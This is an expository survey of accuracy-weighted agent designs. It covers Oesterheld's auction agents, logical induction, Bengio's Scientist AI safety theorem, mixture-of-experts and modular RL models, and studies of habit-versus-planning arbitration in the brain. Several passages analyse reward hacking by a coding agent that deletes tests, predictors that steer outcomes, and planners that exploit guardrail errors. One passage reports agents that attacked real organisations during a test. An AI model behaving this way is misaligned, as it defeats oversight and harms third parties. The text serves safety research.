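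A hypothesis must therefore be accurate to back its promise, but its accuracy matters only if the promise is large enough. This prevents correct predictions about useless actions from dominating the agent's decisions. However, the agent may learn little about the options it avoids.

A falsely pessimistic forecast also does less harm than in Othman and Sandholm's example, where it steered the decision maker away from the better action. If one hypothesis promises 0.2 for an action that succeeds half the time, another can promise 0.5 for the same action and win. The winner in effect exchanges its bid for the reward, much as experts under decision scoring rules hold shares in the outcome, so it gains from a better result and has no reason to prefer a predictable one.

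Promises can still be too low, because the criterion penalises only overestimates. For example, a hypothesis that recommends the only way to earn 0.9 might promise 0.6, win every auction and build up a fortune. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld compared the remedy to competition in an ordinary market. If enough hypotheses recommend the option that earns 0.9, the winning bid rises until there is almost no profit left. Competition between the agent's components then makes its estimates accurate.

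### What such an agent is sure to earn

If the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some minimum reward in each round, its long-run average reward is at least the average of those minimums. The proof is that, as with the sure payment in the pi example, a hypothesis that recommends the guaranteed option and promises the minimum never breaks its promise, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it. The same result holds for random payoffs whose averages the agent can compute, and for sequences such as the digits of pi that only look random to the agent.

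The guarantee covers cases where the environment predicts the agent. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything about itself would face a contradiction, because knowing its own choice would make the other option look better. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5, because whenever it tests the promise of 1, it has chosen the second option and so gets 0.

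An agent's environment can include other agents. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns 0. Defecting guarantees at least 0.2, so each agent earns at least that in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that some pairs of these agents cooperate almost all the time, even though each agent considers only its current reward.

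The two agents in the construction share a random schedule. They cooperate in most rounds, but in a few, one agent tests hypotheses that promise higher reward while the other plays the move that hurts the tester most. The hypothesis "defect and expect 1" then earns 0.2 and gets a bad record. The construction proves that the criterion allows cooperation, but its agents were built to cooperate.

Oesterheld told Filan that an auction agent playing an exact copy of itself would learn to cooperate, because both always make the same move. If hypotheses in the two agents can vary their moves independently, cooperation can break down. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect.

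### Traders that correct beliefs

The auction was partly inspired by a method for forming beliefs about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Programs called traders buy and sell shares at these prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

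For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Once a proof appeared, every share would bring a profit of 50 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar argument to explain why each price must settle. If a price kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

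Traders gain wealth by correcting the market, and they don't need to predict anything. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation costs 45, a trader can buy both for 85 cents and be sure to receive $1, without knowing what the statement means. A trader that agrees with an accurate price earns nothing. This system therefore credits a component for improving the combined forecast, whereas XCS credits a rule for its own accuracy.

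A market for beliefs can test a new component with much less disruption than the auction agent can. The reasoner can give an unproven trader a few cents, so that its trades barely move the prices, and its wealth will grow if it is right. But the auction agent can test a hypothesis about actions only by acting on it. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of advice to exercise more, because someone who ignores it never learns whether it was right. A logical inductor's price for each statement converges, but the auction agent keeps returning to bad choices at longer and longer intervals.

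The auction takes far less computation, because it only has to find the highest bid. The logical inductor has to search for prices at which its traders, taken together, have almost nothing to gain. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", but its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee could be added to their criterion.

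### The long run, the next reward and the reward signal

The guarantees do not cover any fixed number of rounds, so an agent could choose badly a billion times and still satisfy the criterion. The auction can also be extremely slow to try a new hypothesis. With the allowance described above, the tenth hypothesis in the list would need more than 10²¹ rounds to save up the 0.5 it needs to challenge a reliable hypothesis that promises 0.5.

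Dividing the allowance by the square root of the round number, instead of the number itself, would cut this to about 660 rounds. But the agent could then make far more bad choices. After a million rounds, the limit on its average overestimate would be about 140 times as high.

The theory assumes that another decision always follows, so the agent loses at most one round's reward from each bad choice. This lets it safely keep testing forever, but a real agent may face actions that destroy it or cause permanent harm.

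The agent is also short-sighted by design. If a blue box gives a high reward today but causes low rewards for the next thousand rounds, the agent should still take it. Oesterheld suggested in the interview that the auction could give winners a discounted share of later rewards, but had not analysed this in detail. Under that scheme, a hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan might be outbid halfway through by one with a foolish idea. The first hypothesis would have to promise less to allow for that risk, which would make good plans harder to adopt.

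Finally, the theory takes the reward signal as given, so it does not protect against reward hacking. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its tests pass, and honest work passes them 70% of the time. The hypothesis "delete the tests and expect 1" keeps its promise every time. If the class includes that hypothesis, then by the theorem about guaranteed payoffs, the agent's average reward must approach 1. The agent can achieve that only by cheating on nearly all the tasks where honest work would fail.

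## The formal safety argument for a predictor not rewarded for consequences

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a design whose central component is trained only to make accurate predictions from the evidence and is not rewarded for good outcomes. Separate code decides what to do with the predictions, and payoff matters only in that code.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, called the design Scientist AI. They argued that AI systems pick up unwanted goals by imitating people, who have goals such as staying alive, and by learning from rewards for outcomes. Scientist AI instead combines a world model, which proposes theories to explain data, with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to check the actions of less trustworthy agents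 or to help build more capable AI safely. They also argued that more computing power would make the system safer, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it.

The 2025 proposal contained no equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned part of it into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The argument addresses one danger, that the predictor itself develops hidden goals and steers the world towards harm. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

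### Separating facts from claims

Language models first learn to continue text, so they learn what people would write, whether or not it is true. Scientist AI would instead learn from records, each labeled as either a factual observation, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or a "communication act", which specifies who said something, where and when. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The dataset records that the company said this, and that record is true even if the product is dangerous.

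Whether the product really is safe is an unobserved variable, and the predictor has to estimate its probability. Suppose half of all products are safe. Makers of safe products always call them safe, and so do 80% of the makers of unsafe ones. A model that imitated these companies would write "safe" 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a product is safe when its maker calls it safe is only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%.

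This 56% is a posterior probability, which is a probability updated on evidence. The full design starts with a prior, P₀, that covers every causal model of the world it can express and gives more weight to simple ones. Conditioning on the dataset Dₙ gives the posterior Pₙ. The predictor, Q, is a neural network that approximates Pₙ, and its training loss is zero only when all its answers match the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest because they depend on the prior and the data, not on the answers' consequences, but an honest answer can still be wrong.

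Most records outside science are statements people made, so the network might never learn what it means for a claim to be true. To prevent this, training must include a claim's truth among the possible explanations for why someone asserted it. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn to track facts, because one fact can explain many people's statements more simply than a separate explanation for each. They treat this as an assumption that needs testing, and if it fails, the network could come to treat "x is true" as meaning "most sources say x".

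The assumption matters for reward hacking. A coding agent can sometimes earn its reward by deleting the tests. A predictor could instead estimate the probability that the bug is fixed, which deleting the tests doesn't raise. But this helps only if the network's answer is about the bug itself rather than what test logs usually report.

Getting a model to reveal what it has learned, instead of just giving a plausible answer, is called eliciting latent knowledge. In Scientist AI, a second model called the Explainer proposes written statements that might explain the answer, and the predictor gives each one a probability. Training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The 2026 paper acknowledges that this solves only part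 of the problem, because the network could contain information that never appears in its written explanations.

### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose. The player can make the prediction come true by playing badly. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove any reward for making predictions come true in this way. Under it, the training loss, the updates to the network and the choice of which saved version to keep must not depend on the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing the network's answers.

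The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. It may be asked what would happen if the system released a particular answer, and training treats that release as an outside intervention. No training signal passes back through the released answer to reward the predictor for the answer's influence.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Their definition covers every relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for all future tosses of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version the same. Training that favoured predictors for causing heads would fail this test, because it would not equally favour those that caused tails. Bengio and colleagues proved that the posterior has this symmetry.

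In one of their examples, a counter moves one step left or right along a number line, and the released forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, between 25% and 75%. A predictor could drive the counter to +5 by forecasting steps to the right whenever it is below 5 and steps to the left whenever it is above. The symmetry prevents this, because any pull towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5. However, a predictor with the symmetry could still drive the counter to zero, which is its own mirror image.

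The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the world has. It also applies to the training process, not to every network it produces, because a partly trained network makes lopsided errors by chance. The theorem is about how likely those errors are to be dangerous.

### The guardrail and the definition of danger

Code around the predictor, called the scaffold, determines whether to release each answer. It queries the predictor for two probabilities of a harm H chosen by the designers, one if the system releases the answer and one if it withholds the answer. The scaffold converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the log-odds for release exceed those for withholding by at least a threshold α.

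In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55% and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.75, from −4.60 to −0.85, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer.

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so it fails if the predictor underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, its deployment as a whole raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. They measure this increase using the posterior's probabilities, so the definition covers only harm foreseeable from the data, and the theorem doesn't protect against other hazards.

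### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It first groups predictors into loss bands, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. The chance of a dangerous predictor is then at most the largest dangerous share in any band before training, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share:

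ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

- **ν_t** is the probability distribution over the predictors that training might have produced by step t, given its random starting point and other sources of chance.
- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band under the random distribution that training starts from.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction, in any band and at any step.

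If in every band at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training raises that share by a factor of at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The short proof uses the fact that if the dangerous share is below the limit in every band, the average over all bands is too.

A simpler result shows that the system becomes safe in the limit of training if the predictor converges to the posterior and the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place. The theorem adds a bound for every earlier step, when training might produce a dangerous predictor before it reaches a safe one.

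| Assumption | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The labels are reliable, and nobody chose the data to steer the system | A design requirement, without a finished labelling method |
| Only the posterior has zero loss, and training includes enough questions about harm | A design requirement |
| No training signal depends on consequences | A design requirement that is hard to verify from behaviour |
| The posterior is safe behind the guardrail over the whole deployment | Developers must check this for each use |
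| Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band | A geometric argument |
| Training does not greatly increase their share | The lack of any signal that rewards harm |

The fourth assumption doesn't follow from the limit on each answer. Suppose the guardrail lets each answer raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01. If the effects of 1,000 answers added up, the total increase would be 10, which would raise the chance of harm from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment, but they leave its design to future work.

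### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The rarity argument applies to harms that a predictor is unlikely to cause with one ordinary mistake. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could severely damage many initially healthy users. Such harm might require the guardrail to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

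The more general argument treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with a huge number of dimensions, roughly one for each possible question. Suppose there are a million dimensions, and 10,000 of them matter for a particular harm. An error in a random direction has about 1% of its squared length in those 10,000. By the argument's formula, the chance that it has 2% or more there is below 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. Errors large enough to change many answers of all kinds would usually place the predictor in a different loss band.

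Both calculations depend on the errors being unrelated, but a neural network uses the same weights to answer many questions. A single flaw, such as failing to recognise gradual manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example. If one predictor in 100 had that flaw, the dangerous share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and that the geometric argument could fail if harmful errors lie along directions that are common within a loss band. The theorem would still be true, but R_shell might be too large for the bound to be useful.

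### Checking rarity and training dynamics

In practice, nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training predictors from many random starting points, then searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none among 1,000 would support it only weakly, because a sample of that size would probably contain none whether their share was one in 100,000 or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

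The low-loss bands are especially hard to check because R_shell describes predictors before training, and a random network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one's. Ordinary sampling would therefore produce few or no examples in the bands where a trained predictor is likely to fall. Bengio and colleagues point to methods from statistical physics that might help sample such rare cases.

For C_bad, they propose testing whether quantities that affect training, such as gradient size, can distinguish dangerous predictors from others with equal loss. If they can, training could favour the dangerous ones without any reward for harm. For example, a network might learn "familiar requests are harmless" early on because the rule is simple and usually right. If training includes enough questions about harm, this mistake substantially increases the loss, but the theorem has to hold at every step,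 even before training has corrected the mistake.

### Forecasts that influence later data

Within one training run the dataset is fixed, so a forecast cannot change the records used to score it. After deployment, developers may add later events to the dataset for the next training run. If a forecast contributed to a bank run, the next predictor learns from that event, but neither predictor is rewarded for causing it.

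The safety argument covers only one run and one predictor. As Hudson warned, the incentive to steer could return if developers kept the models with the best track records after deployment, even if no single run rewarded steering. To prevent this, the ban on selecting for consequences would have to cover the whole development programme.

A forecast can also affect the event it is about. The 2025 proposal was to ask for forecasts of a world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such a forecast describes the wrong world, because people ask questions in order to read the answers. In the 2026 version, the goal is instead a forecast that would still be right after its release.

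As with the bank run, there may be several such forecasts. In Heitzig's example, investors will read a forecast of a startup's chance of success, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. Heitzig thinks a capable system might learn to exploit any such choice, and proposes a fixed rule that reports a set of probabilities.

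The rule starts with the chance of success if the system gives no answer. It adds the chance that would result from announcing that number, then repeats this step for every combination of the numbers found so far until it produces no new ones. If the startup has a 10% chance without a forecast, and announcing 10% doesn't change that, the rule gives only 10%. This removes the choice between self-fulfilling numbers but leaves out 90%, which is equally self-fulfilling, so Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling number.

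### Using the predictor in an agent

The first use Lu and Bengio plan for the predictor is as a guardrail for existing agents. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the chances that the patch would fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Other code would then compare these estimates with safety limits.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) contains two objections to the guardrail in the 2025 proposal. One is a mathematical result that a filter cannot reliably block all harmful prompts to a more powerful system. The other is that if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent, there is little reason to use the untrusted agent.

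Bengio's longer-term plan is to replace the untrusted agent. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Bengio said the scaffold could use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. XCS similarly separates accuracy from predicted reward.

Choosing actions this way weakens the rarity argument, because a search through many plans can find the predictor's mistakes even if they are rare and uncoordinated. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, and its errors are independent, a planner that submits 10,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

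The argument for the predictor's accuracy has a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues show that if the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions that come up in use, confident errors on those questions become rare, such as answering 96% when the posterior is 85%. But a planner that searches for high-scoring plans could change which questions are common, and may favour those where the predictor is most overconfident.

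Bengio told Wiblin that modified training could give an agent the same kind of guarantees. The paper published that July leaves this to future work and says training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure to steer outcomes. Its safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse or harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

Lu and Bengio therefore treat the predictor as one safeguard alongside limits on access, independent checks and monitoring. They describe tests in which Anthropic's agents attacked three real organisations after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. A predictor given the same false description might also have rated the attacks as harmless, but a working network barrier would have stopped them.

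The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It suggests fine-tuning an existing language model on labelled data to see whether this improves honesty and reasoning, although the full design would not start from such a model. That experiment could test the labelling and the training objective, but it would reveal little about R_shell for a predictor trained from scratch. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Wiblin cites critics who worry that the system will arrive too late to matter. Bengio replied that the stakes justify trying several approaches, even though none is guaranteed to work.

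## Modules weighted by prediction error in computer models and in the brain

An agent can also weight its components by how accurately they predict, without removing any of them, as in the version of XCS that Kovacs and Kerber ran without a genetic algorithm. Neural network researchers have built agents that do this, and neuroscientists have used the same idea to explain how the brain shifts between planning and habit.

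### Experts that compete for each example

A single neural network that learns several different tasks often learns slowly, because each correction for one task disturbs what it has learned about the others. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) divided the work among several small networks, called experts. A separate gating network takes each input and sets the probability of using each expert.

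Earlier designs blended the experts' outputs and trained them to reduce the error of the blend. Each expert then learned to correct whatever the others got wrong, so many of them ended up working on every example. Jacobs and colleagues scored each expert on its own complete answer instead. If p is the probability that the gating network gives an expert, and d is the distance between the expert's answer and the right one, the expert's share of the learning is

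share = p × exp(−d²/2) / (the sum of the same quantity over all experts)

Suppose two experts start with equal probabilities, and their answers are off by 1 and 2. Their shares are then 0.82 and 0.18. Each expert's correction is its share times its error, which gives 0.82 for the better expert and 0.36 for the worse one. If the shares depended only on the gating network's probabilities, the worse expert would get twice the correction of the better one. Under the new rule, the expert that is already closest improves fastest on that kind of example, so the experts specialise.

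Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers, using 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts needed about 1,100 passes through the training data, while ordinary networks of similar size needed 2,200 to 2,400. All of them classified 90% of the test examples correctly, so the mixtures' advantage was faster training. In every run, only two or three experts ended up contributing to the output.

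An expert's accuracy is a less reliable measure of its usefulness in an agent than in a vowel classifier, because a classifier only has to predict well, while an agent also has to act.

### Pairing each predictor with a controller

A gating network has to decide which expert to use from the input alone, which is hard if the situation has changed in a way the input doesn't show. Doya, Samejima and colleagues (2002), in *Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let prediction errors decide instead. Each module in their system, MMRL, has a predictor, which forecasts how the environment will change, and a controller, which recommends actions. After each step, the system compares every predictor's forecast with what happened and calculates a responsibility signal for each module:

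λᵢ = exp(−eᵢ²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ²/2σ²)

Here eᵢ is the prediction error of module i, and the responsibilities add up to 1. The constant σ sets the system's error tolerance. The table shows two modules with errors of 0.5 and 1.5, whose controllers output turning forces of +4 and −2.

| σ | Responsibility of module 1 | Responsibility of module 2 | Combined action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.47 | +1.17 |
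| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | +2.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | +3.89 |

The modules share control almost equally when σ is large, but the better predictor takes over when σ is small. In one set of simulations, Doya and colleagues started with a large σ and moved it towards twice the average prediction error, so the competition became stricter as the predictors improved. This avoids giving full control to a module that happened to predict slightly better before any of them had learned much.

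The responsibility signal weights the modules' predictions and actions, and sets how much each predictor and controller learns. If a reward is 10 points better than expected and σ is 1, the first controller learns from 7.3 of those points and the second from 2.7. The controllers therefore still learn what to do from task reward, while the accuracy of each module's predictions determines how much its controller contributes to the action and learns from the result.

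### A hunter and a pendulum

Doya and colleagues first simulated a hunter chasing prey on a 7-by-7 grid that wraps around at the edges. In each trial, the prey moved in one of four diagonal directions, and the hunter was not told which. The hunter gained 10 points for catching the prey and lost 1 point for each step.

MMRL caught the prey in close to the smallest possible average number of steps, and each of its four modules specialised in one direction of the prey's movement. Doya and colleagues also tested a modular system that assigned responsibility according to how well each module predicted future reward. It did not do significantly better than ordinary Q-learning, and in most runs its modules failed to specialise. This is probably because the direction of a distant prey hardly changes the expected reward, even though a single step reveals which way the prey is moving. Both modular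 systems gave more responsibility to modules that predicted accurately, so the difference in results depended on what the modules had to predict.

The second task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. With two modules, one learned to predict the pendulum's motion near the bottom and the other near the top. The first controller pushed the pendulum away from the bottom. As it rose, the second predictor became more accurate, so the second controller took over and balanced it, a sequence nobody had programmed. Learning was fastest with two modules, and even with eight it was much faster than in a non-modular actor-critic agent.

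Doya and colleagues then trained four modules on one pendulum for 50 trials, and afterwards alternated it with another that was ten times as long and a fifth of the mass. At first the agent failed with the new pendulum and got worse with the old one. After about 80 trials, different modules had specialized in each pendulum and the agent could swing up both.

### The same physics with a different goal

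In these tasks, knowing how the world moves is enough to choose the right controller. *MOSAIC for Multiple-Reward Environments* (Sugimoto, Haruno and colleagues, 2012) tested a task where the agent also needs to know which movements are rewarded. A pendulum earned the most reward for leaning left in some blocks of trials and right in others. Wind was also either present or absent, which gave four conditions.

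MMRL could detect wind, which changes how the pendulum moves, but not a change of goal, since the pendulum moves the same way whichever side earns the reward. It therefore gave the same module control for both goals, and what the module learned for one goal interfered with what it learned for the other.

Sugimoto and colleagues proposed MOSAIC-MR, a system with separate predictors for movement and immediate reward. Each controller gets responsibility according to how well it predicts its own future reward. The table gives the average final reward per block over ten runs.

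| Condition | Single controller | MMRL | MOSAIC-MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean left, no wind | 2.7 | −2.8 | 7.4 |
| Lean right, no wind | 1.1 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| Lean left, wind | −0.6 | −1.3 | 5.7 |
| Lean right, wind | −0.8 | −0.4 | 6.0 |

MMRL learned to lean right in still air but did badly in the other three conditions. Its average over all four was slightly lower than that of a single controller with no modules. MOSAIC-MR did well in all four, but Sugimoto and colleagues had trained its predictors before its controllers, which made the early learning easier. They warn that its flexibility could be a disadvantage if all its parts had to learn at once.

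### Planning and habit in rats

Psychologists have long studied a similar division of control in animals. In a typical experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet. The researchers then make the food less attractive, for example by pairing it with illness, and test whether the rats still press the lever when no food arrives. Moderately trained rats press much less, but rats with extensive training keep pressing.

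Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), explained this with two controllers. The planning controller works out where each action leads and how much the result is worth now. The habit controller stores a single value for each action, learned from past rewards, with no record of which food the action produced. For each action, their model uses the value from the less uncertain controller. It then tends to choose the action with the higher value.

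Planning makes better use of limited experience, because a new fact about an outcome can immediately change the value of every action that leads to that outcome. But each step of planning adds some error, since a brain can't explore every possible future. Habitual values take more experience to learn, but recalling them avoids this error because it doesn't require planning. In simulations, planning therefore controlled lever pressing early in training, and habit took over later.

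The model also reproduced two exceptions to the switch from planning to habit. Entering the food tray stays under planning even after long training, because it is only one step from the food. Lever pressing also stays under planning when rats have two actions that earn two different foods, because their experience is spread over more possibilities. The switch depends on the assumption that planning errors accumulate with each step. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the pattern of results rather than exact response rates.

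Unlike the error measure in XCS, their measure of uncertainty doesn't penalise a controller for random rewards. If a learner starts with no information about an action, and the action earns 1 on 50 of 100 trials and 0 on the rest, the learner's uncertainty about the true average is only about 0.05, even though it still can't predict the next reward.

A controller with low uncertainty can still be wrong. When the food becomes unattractive, the habit controller's stored value stays high and its uncertainty low, because the controller has not yet learned from the new outcome. The overtrained rat keeps working for food it no longer wants, for much the same reason that MMRL kept leaning to the right.

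### Reliability signals in the human brain

In 2014, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty looked for the process that decides between the two systems in people, in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*. According to Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*, participants in a brain scanner moved through on-screen rooms by choosing left or right twice, then collected the coins in the last room. In some rounds, they could exchange only one colour of coin for money. They learned which colour beforehand, and planning helped them find it. In other rounds, they could exchange every colour, which favoured habit. The researchers also varied how reliably a choice led to the expected room.

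They then compared several computational models with the participants' choices. In the model that fitted best, an "arbitrator" estimates each system's reliability from its recent prediction errors and gives the more reliable one more control. The planning system's errors are about which room comes next, and the habit system's are about reward. Activity in two regions at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, matched the arbitrator's estimates.

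The connection between these regions and the posterior putamen, an area involved in habit, changed depending on which system was more reliable. The researchers found no such change in connections with planning areas. This suggests that the arbitrator works mainly by increasing or decreasing the influence of habit.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, testing 24 participants and scanning 22 of them. Each choice led to one of two rooms with odds of either 90/10 or 50/50, and the second stage offered either two or four options. People planned more when they had four options, except when the rooms were also unpredictable. Kim and colleagues had expected the extra options to make people rely on habit. Activity in the inferior prefrontal cortex again reflected reliability, but complexity changed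 the signal, so prediction error alone does not explain whether habit or planning controls behavior.

Judging the planner by its errors is also a problem in the 50% condition, because even a planner that knows the exact odds will keep mispredicting the next room and so look unreliable. Yet in Kim and colleagues' simulations, a pure planner made better choices than a pure habit learner in all four conditions. Shifting control to habit because of these errors would therefore have led to worse choices, although it might have saved effort.

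Other studies support parts of this account. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* (2021), which scanned 28 people, again linked errors in predicting the next state and errors in predicting reward to different brain areas. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020) studied how people choose between advice and their own experience, and found activity overlapping the prefrontal area that Lee and colleagues had identified. The area may therefore help weigh sources of information in general.

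The separation between the two systems is less well established. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, found that the signal in the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain, reflected both systems' predictions in about the same proportions as people's choices did. They had expected it to carry only the habit system's reward errors. Ding (2025), in *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, also found both kinds of learning signal in the striatum in a large sample.

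Ding's behavioural experiments suggest that three kinds of prediction error guide the choice between systems, one more than Lee and colleagues had used. The third is the planning system's error about reward. People with strong obsessive-compulsive tendencies showed a stronger signal for this error in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area involved in monitoring mistakes, and Ding links this to their greater reliance on habit. If the brain exaggerates the planning system's errors, that system would seem less reliable than it is.

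### What brain scans show about credit

These scans show that activity in an area rises and falls with a number calculated from a model. This is evidence that the brain carries information related to reliability, but the activity could instead reflect something that varies with reliability, such as difficulty or confidence. A model the researchers didn't try might also fit better than the best one they tried.

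Most of this evidence is about which module controls the next action. In MMRL, the responsibility signal also determines which module learns, but a scan taken during a choice doesn't show which connections between neurons will strengthen afterwards. Doya and colleagues cite scans of people learning to use new tools, in which a large area of the cerebellum was active at first and a smaller area after long training. This would be expected if many modules compete and a few specialise, but practice might shrink the active area for other reasons.

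Damaging or switching off a brain area gives better evidence of its causal role. Daw and colleagues cite experiments in which overtrained rats stopped acting out of habit when researchers disabled their infralimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. The area is therefore necessary for habits to keep control of behavior, but it might support habits directly instead of comparing how reliable the modules are.

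*Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* describes a similar ambiguity in monkeys that could learn either which object to choose or which side. Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum relied more on side and responded faster. A general shift in preference toward choosing by side, perhaps because it takes less effort, was enough to explain this without any fault in how the monkeys weighed the two strategies.

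### Judging a module by its prediction error

In MMRL, a module's responsibility depends on how well its predictor does, so it can stay high even when the module's controller is bad. Suppose the bottom module's controller did nothing. A pendulum hanging at rest is very easy to predict, so the module's predictor would be almost perfect and its responsibility would stay near 1, but the reward would stay at its lowest possible value. MMRL avoids this because its controllers learn from task reward, so the bottom controller learns to push the pendulum out of the region where its own predictor does best.

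Making modules predict reward as well, as MOSAIC-MR does, solves the problem of changing goals, but a module can still predict accurately while receiving little reward. For example, a controller that leaves the pendulum hanging and correctly expects very little reward has no prediction error. A system that gives control directly to the most accurate module could therefore select this controller, whereas XCS compares predicted rewards before it acts.

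Blending the actions of two good controllers can also produce a bad action. If one steers a car left around a tree, the other steers right, and both predict the car's motion equally well, averaging their actions sends the car into the tree.

It is safer to use accuracy to decide which module's estimate of an action's value to rely on, then choose the action with the highest estimated value. Daw and colleagues' model does this, and so did MMRL in the hunting task, where responsibility weighted the modules' estimates of each action's value. In the pendulum task, responsibility weighted the modules' actions instead.

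Even then, the agent tests the estimates only on the actions it takes. *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* (2021) models human learning with a mixture of experts whose responsibilities depend on their errors in predicting reward. The model scores all the experts on the same choice and outcome, which makes the comparison fair. But an expert that badly undervalues an action nobody takes loses no responsibility for it, as with the false forecast in Othman and Sandholm's example.

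Low prediction error is good evidence that a module accurately models the situations it has encountered, but weak evidence that its controller should choose the agent's actions. Studies of learned world models also find this gap between accurate prediction and good control. To judge the controller, a developer has to let it act and measure the task reward it earns, or estimate that reward with a predictor that has been tested on the actions the controller would take.

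## Experiments on whether accurate world models earn more reward

Many agents use a single world model to decide what to do, so its mistakes can affect every action. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent acts, records what happens, and trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and the chosen action. Some agents then plan at every step by simulating many sequences of actions in the model and taking the first action of the best sequence. Others train a policy on simulated experience, which researchers call training in imagination. Both methods reduce the number of trials in the real environment, where mistakes can be expensive or dangerous.

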